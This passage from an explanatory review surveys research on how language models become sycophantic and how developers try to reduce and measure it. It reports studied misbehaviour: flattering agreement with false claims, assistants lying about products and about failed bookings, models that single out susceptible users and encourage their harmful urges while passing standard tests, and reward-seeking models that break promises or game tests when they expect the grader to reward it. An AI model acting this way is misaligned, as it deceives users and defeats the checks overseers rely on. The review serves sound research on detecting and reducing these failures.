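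SFT and preference data activated the direction to a similar degree on average. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and in all three cases the four highest-scoring datasets came from SFT. The researchers suggest that most exposure to sycophancy occurs during SFT.

This analysis is much weaker than the test results. OLMo 3's top dataset consists of arithmetic problems about named people, such as a farmer called Mr. Johnson who weighs his cows, and Tülu 3's contains similar problems. The direction may be detecting names and cheerful wording, which the researchers noticed were common in high-scoring examples. When they artificially strengthened the direction, SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 wrote clearly more sycophantic replies, but OLMo 3's score rose only from 27.2 to 28.0 out of 100.

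Comparing averages also doesn't account for how preference training works. In SFT, training on agreeable answers makes the model more agreeable. Preference training pushes the model towards one answer and away from another, so if both are equally agreeable, there is no reason to expect the training to change how much the model agrees, however high their average. The difference between the two answers matters more, and in all three models' data, the preferred answers did activate the direction more strongly than the rejected ones.

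### The same checkpoints under a different test

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested the same OLMo 3 checkpoints and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study answered correctly, and objected to each answer in 11 ways. OLMo 3 abandoned 12% of its right answers after SFT and 32% after preference training, so SFT had produced only about 38% of the later rate. The last training stage made little difference.

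The two tests apply different amounts of pressure. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, every objection names a wrong answer, which Gupta and colleagues found usually makes models give way more often. After SFT, OLMo 3 already abandoned 60.5% of its right answers overall and 86.7% on medical questions, which left less room for an increase. On mathematics questions, the rate rose from 46.9% after SFT to 53.5% after preference training and 60.6% in the final model. The medical rate fell at the same time, so the combined rate rose by only 3.3 points.

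Blank and colleagues then retrained the model on altered data to find the cause. OLMo 3's preference data contains hardly any human choices. For about half of it, the developers paired answers from a large model, Qwen3-32B, with answers from a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, and automatically labelled the large model's answers as better. For nearly all the rest, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers from a pool written by 23 models. Training only on the Qwen pairs produced a rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the tiny model's answers counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%.

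In the test, Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and the trained model seems to have picked up this difference. Across 15 training runs with different pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' rates predicted the trained model's rate well (R² = 0.76). But larger models also tended to give in more often, so the ratio partly reflects their difference in size. The trained model may have acquired some other trait of large models that makes it give in.

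Anyone who audited the training pairs for sycophancy would have approved them. Only 4% involve more than one exchange, and only 11 of about 260,000 include a user correcting a fact. An automated judge found agreement with the user in 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When just one of the two answers endorsed a false claim, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

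That is a problem for studies that judge preference data by reading it, including the one by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. Such a study can show that people rarely reward inappropriate agreement, but not that training on their choices is safe. The transfer also seems to depend on contrasting two answers. When Blank and colleagues used ordinary SFT on the preferred answers alone, the rate rose by less than half as much as it did with DPO. Six other methods that learn from contrasts raised it at least as much as DPO.

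The effect doesn't always appear. Tülu 3's developers also had a GPT model judge answers from a pool of models, but Tülu 3's rate fell slightly during preference training. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled. SmolLM3's result is harder to explain, because preference training made it abandon fewer right answers even though one of its two preference datasets, judging by the dataset's name, also pairs Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-0.6B. The other dataset, SmolLM3's smaller size or the different test may account for this.

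### Training for warmth

A model can also become sycophantic without further preference training. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They used SFT to train five existing models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies, then asked the models questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories.

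The warmer models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average than the original models', and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief. About four of those 11 points reflect greater susceptibility to false beliefs. The rest isn't sycophancy, since the warm models also made more mistakes when the user expressed no belief.

Sadness had a similar effect. When the user mentioned feeling sad, the gap between the warm and original models grew from 6.8 points to 11.9, even when the user had said nothing false. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

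Warmth is the likely cause, given the controls. Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and these cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test. Instructing a model to be warm, instead of training it, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

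All five models had already been through their developers' usual training, which for GPT-4o includes preference training, so the new data may have brought out a tendency that an earlier stage had created. The experiment shows that SFT alone can make such a model more sycophantic, even when the new replies are no less accurate than the originals. It does not show that SFT would have the same effect on a model that had never learned from anyone's approval.

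### Grading for supportiveness

The instructions given to automated judges can introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies, from 3,602 that models express in real conversations. They asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

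They then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning, with a judge applying either these criteria or criteria for the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained for the selected values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases, compared with 36.93% for those trained for the opposite values. The gap of 2.95 points was small, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at almost 6 points. It had been 1.66 points at step 500, so longer training might well have widened it further.

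The selected values raised inappropriate agreement by only about 2 points compared with a judge that had neutral instructions. The opposite values lowered it, which accounts for the other point of the gap. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values at random, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can cause sycophancy by asking for something that sounds admirable, but it can't show how often this happens by accident.

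### Sharing the blame between stages

These results are easier to reconcile if preference training multiplies a tendency that earlier stages have created. In the simple formula, the odds of agreeing after training are the starting odds times a factor. Suppose SFT raises a model's rate of agreeing from 1% to 10%, and preference training with β = 0.1 then raises it to 79%. If we subtract each checkpoint's rate from the next, SFT appears to add 9 points and preference training 69. But if the developer had kept the rate at 1% during SFT, the same preference training would have raised it only to 26%. SFT therefore raised the final rate by 53 points, though most of that increase appeared only after preference training.

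Scores from successive checkpoints therefore can't show how much each training stage contributes to sycophancy. They do show when it appears, and on most of the tests in *Don't Blame The Preferences* it appears before preference training. This is good evidence that preference training isn't the only source.

It is weaker evidence about human approval, because OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 learned mostly from the choices of AI judges or from automatic pairings of answers from strong and weak models, and SmolLM3 reused Tülu 3's preference data. Preference training might have had a larger effect if crowdworkers or users had chosen the answers. Human approval may also have shaped the SFT data, since other models that had already been through preference training wrote much of it. The researchers acknowledge that they can't trace this influence.

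As a preliminary check, they examined pairs of replies by Reddit users, counting the more popular reply as the preferred one. The popular reply activated the agreement direction more strongly in only about 52% of pairs. This suggests that readers prefer agreement very slightly, but most of these readers were judging replies to someone else's question. The users whose thumbs-up ratings OpenAI turned into a reward for GPT-4o were judging replies to themselves.

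None of these experiments reproduces that situation. They use fixed datasets or automated judges, and the models they train from scratch or trace through every stage have at most 8 billion parameters. A company that trains on its users' ratings can keep collecting new ones, including ratings of the flattering replies that its last round of training produced. The closest available data come from Chatbot Arena, where people rated answers to their own messages and favoured agreement with invalid moral claims by 23.4 points. Nobody has yet published a comparison of models trained on those votes with models trained on independent raters' choices.

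## Training against sycophancy and checking whether it worked

A developer can try to reduce sycophancy without knowing which stage of training caused it. But most remedies teach a model to give less weight to its users' opinions, which are sometimes right. The developer therefore has to check both that the model flatters users less and that it still takes their opinions into account.

### Changing the examples

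In 2023, Wei and colleagues showed that models would accept a false sum if the user did. They also proposed one of the first remedies, which was to fine-tune models on generated questions and answers that separated the truth of a claim from the user's opinion of it. According to *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), this significantly reduced sycophancy on prompts that weren't in the training data.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when most users' claims are valid, raters may have good reasons to reward agreement and still teach a model to agree regardless of whether the user is right. Suppose each of 1,000 comparisons contains one reply that agrees with the user and one that doesn't, and the user is right in 800 of them. If raters choose the agreeing reply 80% of the time when the user is right and 20% when the user is wrong, it wins 680 comparisons. A reward model could then predict the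 raters' choice 68% of the time by always favoring agreement. If the developer rebalanced the data so that users were right in half of the comparisons, the agreeing reply would win half, and a reward model would have to assess the claims to beat chance.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend this kind of reweighting but didn't test its effect on a trained model. It probably wouldn't have helped with the OLMo 3 data that Blank and colleagues examined, where users hardly ever corrected a fact but training still made the model more sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* recommends starting earlier, with the data for pre-training and SFT.

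### The same answer with and without the user's opinion

Consistency training uses the model's own answers as training examples. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) ask a model a plain question, such as what 2 + 2 is, and record its answer. They then add a remark to the question in which the user says they like a wrong option, and train the model to answer as it did before. In a second version, they train the model's internal activity, instead of its answer, to match what it was without the remark.

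The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion. The last column gives the results for DPO, which used the model's answer to the plain question as the preferred reply and its answer after the remark as the rejected one.

| Model | Before training | Consistent answers | Consistent internal activity | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 72.0 |
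| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 66.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 73.0 |

Both kinds of consistency training improved all four Gemma models by roughly 10 to 15 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only commercial model, improved less. It had less room to improve, but training on consistent answers also removed a smaller share of its failures, about 23% compared with 36% for Gemma 3 27B. DPO made Gemini considerably worse, and the experiment doesn't show why.

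Training a model to answer consistently barely changed its accuracy on plain questions, as long as the training answers were its own. When Irpan and colleagues instead trained Gemini on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it followed wrong suggestions more often than before.

Every user remark in the training and test data was wrong, so these results can't show whether the models would still accept a good suggestion. If a model gets a question wrong on its own, the method trains it to repeat that mistake. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that models might learn to ignore too much.

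Consistency is also harder to define for the woman whose partner came home late. Her account of the evening puts pressure on the model, but it is the only evidence the model has, so a developer can't remove it to see what the model would say without it. The developer could remove a plea to be told she isn't in the wrong, because it adds no information about the evening. Such pleas had the clearest effect in Huang and colleagues' experiment, so training models to ignore them could meaningfully reduce sycophancy.

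Prompts can also reduce sycophancy without training. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) prompted six models to consider what they would have answered if the user had suggested the opposite. This reduced sycophancy to nearly zero and left the models responsive to real evidence. Telling the models not to be sycophantic helped moderately but sometimes backfired.

In *Beacon*, Pandey, Puniya and colleagues (2025) saw much more backfiring. They asked 12 models to choose the better of two prepared replies, one principled and one sycophantic, then repeated the test with a warning tailored to each model's typical mistakes. Three models mostly failed to answer in the required format. Of the other nine, six did worse with the warning, and Gemma 2 27B's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 61.3%, or 24 fewer correct answers out of 75. However, *Beacon* only measures whether a model can recognise a sycophantic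 reply, and a model that recognises one might still write one.

### Rewarding advice after the outcome

A developer can also change when raters judge the model. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama models as shopping assistants. The assistant could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger model played the customer and decided what to buy. In one version it rated the assistant straight after the conversation, and in the other it first learned whether the product met its requirements. Assistants trained on immediate ratings learned to mislead customers, for example by claiming that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't.

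Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people. They scored each person's decision from −1, for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement, to 1, for buying the cheapest one that did. Buying nothing scored 0.

| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
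| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Quality of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that relied on them couldn't have told which assistant was misleading its customers. This supports asking users to rate advice again once they know how it turned out.

Hindsight training reduced sycophancy in general much less. On a standard test where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the one trained on hindsight ratings 0.667. Shopping also suits the method unusually well, because a television either has the feature or doesn't. To simulate what happens after the quarrel, a model would have to guess, from the woman's description alone, how her partner reacts when she confronts him. Liang and colleagues keep the simulated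 outcome independent of the assistant's replies, so the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes, but the simulation can still contain the user's own mistakes.

Another option is to reward several qualities separately. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for five things: resisting pressure, keeping a consistent position, avoiding needless agreement, staying faithful to the context and being factually correct. Sycophancy fell in all five models they trained, by up to 17 points on a form of pressure not used in training. The first three rewards all encourage firmness, so the last two have to keep the model open to correction.

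Shapira and colleagues instead derive a mathematical limit on preference training. They look for the model closest to the one ordinary training would produce that is no more sycophantic than the starting model. In the earlier calculation, training raised a model's rate of agreeing from 10% to 79%. Their limit would scale down the probability of every agreeing reply until the total was 10% again, while preserving any preference for clearer or better-written replies among them. The developer would still need a reliable way to identify sycophantic replies, and the limit wouldn't remove any sycophancy the model had already learned from SFT.

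### Steering a model's internal activity

Researchers can make a behaviour more or less common by strengthening or weakening a direction in a model's internal activity, which they call activation steering. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, strengthening such a direction made two models more sycophantic.

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) used steering to test whether agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims and praise are separate inside a model. Their prompts covered arithmetic and simple facts that the models already knew. In the early layers, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to 0.07. The direction for praise was nearly unrelated to both throughout.

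Steering Qwen3-30B along the direction for false agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 points on average, and the rates of the other two behaviours by about 1 point at most. The behaviours were less separable in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering praise changed its rate by 38.8 points and the rate of another behaviour by 7.9. Training a model not to accept false sums may therefore not reduce how much it praises users.

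These experiments are weaker evidence that steering can reduce sycophancy. The models almost never agreed with false claims before steering, so the main tests made them more sycophantic. Vennemeyer and colleagues also added the praise to their example replies themselves, and a model may represent flattery differently when it occurs naturally.

Pandey and colleagues steered a Llama model away from sycophancy by grouping its mistakes into clusters and using a different correction for each. Its accuracy rose from 55.6%, barely better than guessing, to 68.9%. The test had only 45 questions, so the model got 31 right instead of 25. A net gain of six is statistically significant at the 5% level only if steering turned no right answers into wrong ones.

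### Overcorrection

Suppose ten nurses each question one of a model's answers about drug doses, and seven of the answers are right and three are wrong. A model that ignores every objection leaves three wrong doses in place. A model that accepts the three corrections but also abandons one of the seven right answers leaves only one wrong dose, yet its regressive rate is 14% instead of 0%. A test that reported only regressive change would rank the first model higher, even though it is more dangerous.

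In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) found that training can push real models in this direction. They measured how often a model drops a right answer when the user suggests a wrong one without evidence (unsupported yielding) and how often it corrects a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence (rational updating). They then used DPO to train four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to resist user pressure.

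On a set of fact-checking questions, this training reduced Llama 3.1 8B's yielding by 32.9 points. But it reduced updating by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference note, and by 48.9 points when the user presented the same evidence as their own claim. Yielding fell in 12 of the 16 combinations of four models and four question sets. In nine of those 12, updating got worse on at least one of the two measures, though sometimes only slightly. The four combinations where yielding didn't fall all involved Qwen3 8B, which had rarely yielded before the training and did so more often after it.

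The damage doesn't always occur. On questions about obscure people and things, Llama 3.1 8B yielded 41.9 percentage points less often and updated about 10 points more often. Training for both goals at once also helped, but it didn't improve both in seven of the 16 combinations. Ma and colleagues found the same trade-off with steering and with SFT in the style of Wei and colleagues.

Ma and colleagues suggest that this happens because yielding and updating use many of the same internal components. Their finding may not conflict with the separate directions in Vennemeyer and colleagues' experiments, because the two teams compared different behaviours. Vennemeyer and colleagues looked at agreement with true claims that the model already knew, which doesn't require it to change its mind, while Ma and colleagues looked at whether a model could correct its own mistake. A remedy could easily leave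 a model willing to agree with what it already believes but unable to learn from the user.

Lee found that caving and self-correction behave like a single tendency to change answers when the model lacks room to finish its reasoning, but like two separate tendencies when it has enough. Allowing full replies may therefore make it easier to reduce caving without also reducing self-correction. Developers can detect overcorrection by pairing each measure of sycophancy with one that a stubborn or cold model would fail.

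| What the remedy should reduce | What to measure alongside it |
|---|---|
| Abandoning right answers under pushback | Correcting wrong answers under pushback |
| Yielding to an objection without evidence | Updating when the user supplies evidence |
| Accepting a user's wrong suggestion | Accepting a user's right suggestion |
| Agreeing with claims that need correction | Challenging claims that are valid |
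| Flattery | Appropriate warmth |

### Two users in a hundred

Even a good pair of average scores can hide how the model treats a few users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to the model as if it were a therapist. Most gave good ratings to sound advice, but some gave them to replies that encouraged harmful urges, such as using drugs. The model could infer from a user's background which group they belonged to.

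When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model still learned to identify them and encourage their harmful urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no worse than the original model on Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests. Even models trained entirely on susceptible users often showed no change on those tests.

An average can conceal this. If a model encourages harm in 90% of its replies to 2% of users and in none of its replies to anyone else, the overall rate is 1.8%. The hypothetical judge from the earlier discussion of judge error would report 6.4%, compared with 5% for a model that never encourages harm. A standard test might miss this behavior entirely, because its prompts contain no sign that the user is susceptible.

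Williams and colleagues tested two obvious safeguards, and neither was reliable. They first mixed in safety data, up to 75% of the training examples. The harmful behaviour hardly declined, but the models scored better on the standard tests. They also had GPT-4o mini remove problematic conversations from the training data, with mixed results. In a travel-booking task, a model trained without this filter learned to lie that failed bookings had succeeded. With the filter, it learned to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to recognise as misconduct.

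The experiment used simulated users and a small model, so it shows that approval signals can produce this kind of targeting, but not that they have done so in a real product. Five months after Williams and colleagues published it, OpenAI added thumbs ratings from real users to GPT-4o's training. In its accounts of the failed update, OpenAI describes flattery of users in general. To find out whether the model also treated susceptible people differently, the company would have to compare the model's replies to different kinds of users.

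### What the model expects the grader to want

A score can also improve because the model has learned what the grader rewards. According to Ye and colleagues, Denison and colleagues (2024) found that models trained to seek approval in simple interactions could progress to more strategic ways of getting reward, and that standard safety training didn't reliably prevent this.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) tested whether models give more weight to their grader's preferences as training goes on. They took an early and a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish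 only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 points. The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader valued honesty, so a developer who tested only that case would have concluded that training had made the model more trustworthy. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints also tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers on matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use.

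These checkpoints come from a training run without safety training, and none of the tasks involved flattering anyone. Højmark and colleagues also caution that a model may reason about graders in coding tasks but rely on simpler habits in ordinary chat. Still, the same thing could happen when a developer uses an automated judge to train against sycophancy. The model might learn what this judge penalises and avoid it only where it predicts a similar judge will score the response. Its scores would then improve more than its behaviour in other conversations.

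Models also sometimes recognise a test and choose the answer the evaluator seems to want. Højmark and colleagues give examples from several models' written reasoning, but because they selected these examples, we can't tell from them how often this happens or how much it lowers sycophancy scores. A scripted "Are you sure?" after a multiple-choice question is presumably easy to recognise. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does, makes a test harder to detect.

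### What would confirm an improvement

A developer who has trained a model to resist one kind of sycophancy should test it on others. OpenAI reported large reductions for GPT-5, but Ye and colleagues point out that the model was still substantially sycophantic on *ELEPHANT*'s requests for advice. A remedy aimed at factual errors could be tested on praise, using the measure in *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), which found that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of the user's work. Mohsin and colleagues' gain of up to 17 points on an unfamiliar form of pressure is encouraging, but they tested whether models give in on answers, so the result doesn't show that the models would be more honest about a bad poem.

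The final test should use a judge that wasn't used in training, preferably one from another model family. People should also label a fresh sample of the new model's replies.

To attribute an improvement to the remedy, the developer needs a comparison model trained the same way but without the remedy. Anthropic had no such model when sycophancy about relationships halved in its stress test. Training a second large model is expensive, but a developer could start from the same checkpoint and run only the last training stage twice, with and without the remedy. Repeating each version a few times would show how much the results vary by chance.

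Comparing the two models in ordinary use would then take fairly few conversations. If the remedy halved the rate of sycophancy from 9% to 4.5%, and the grading were perfect, about 490 conversations with each model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting the same change among a group that makes up 2% of users would take more than 24,000 randomly chosen conversations with each model, so the developer would need to seek out that group. The developer could look for users who often give a thumbs-up to replies that independent readers consider harmful. Those users have the most influence on a model trained to exploit approval, and the average could improve without helping them.
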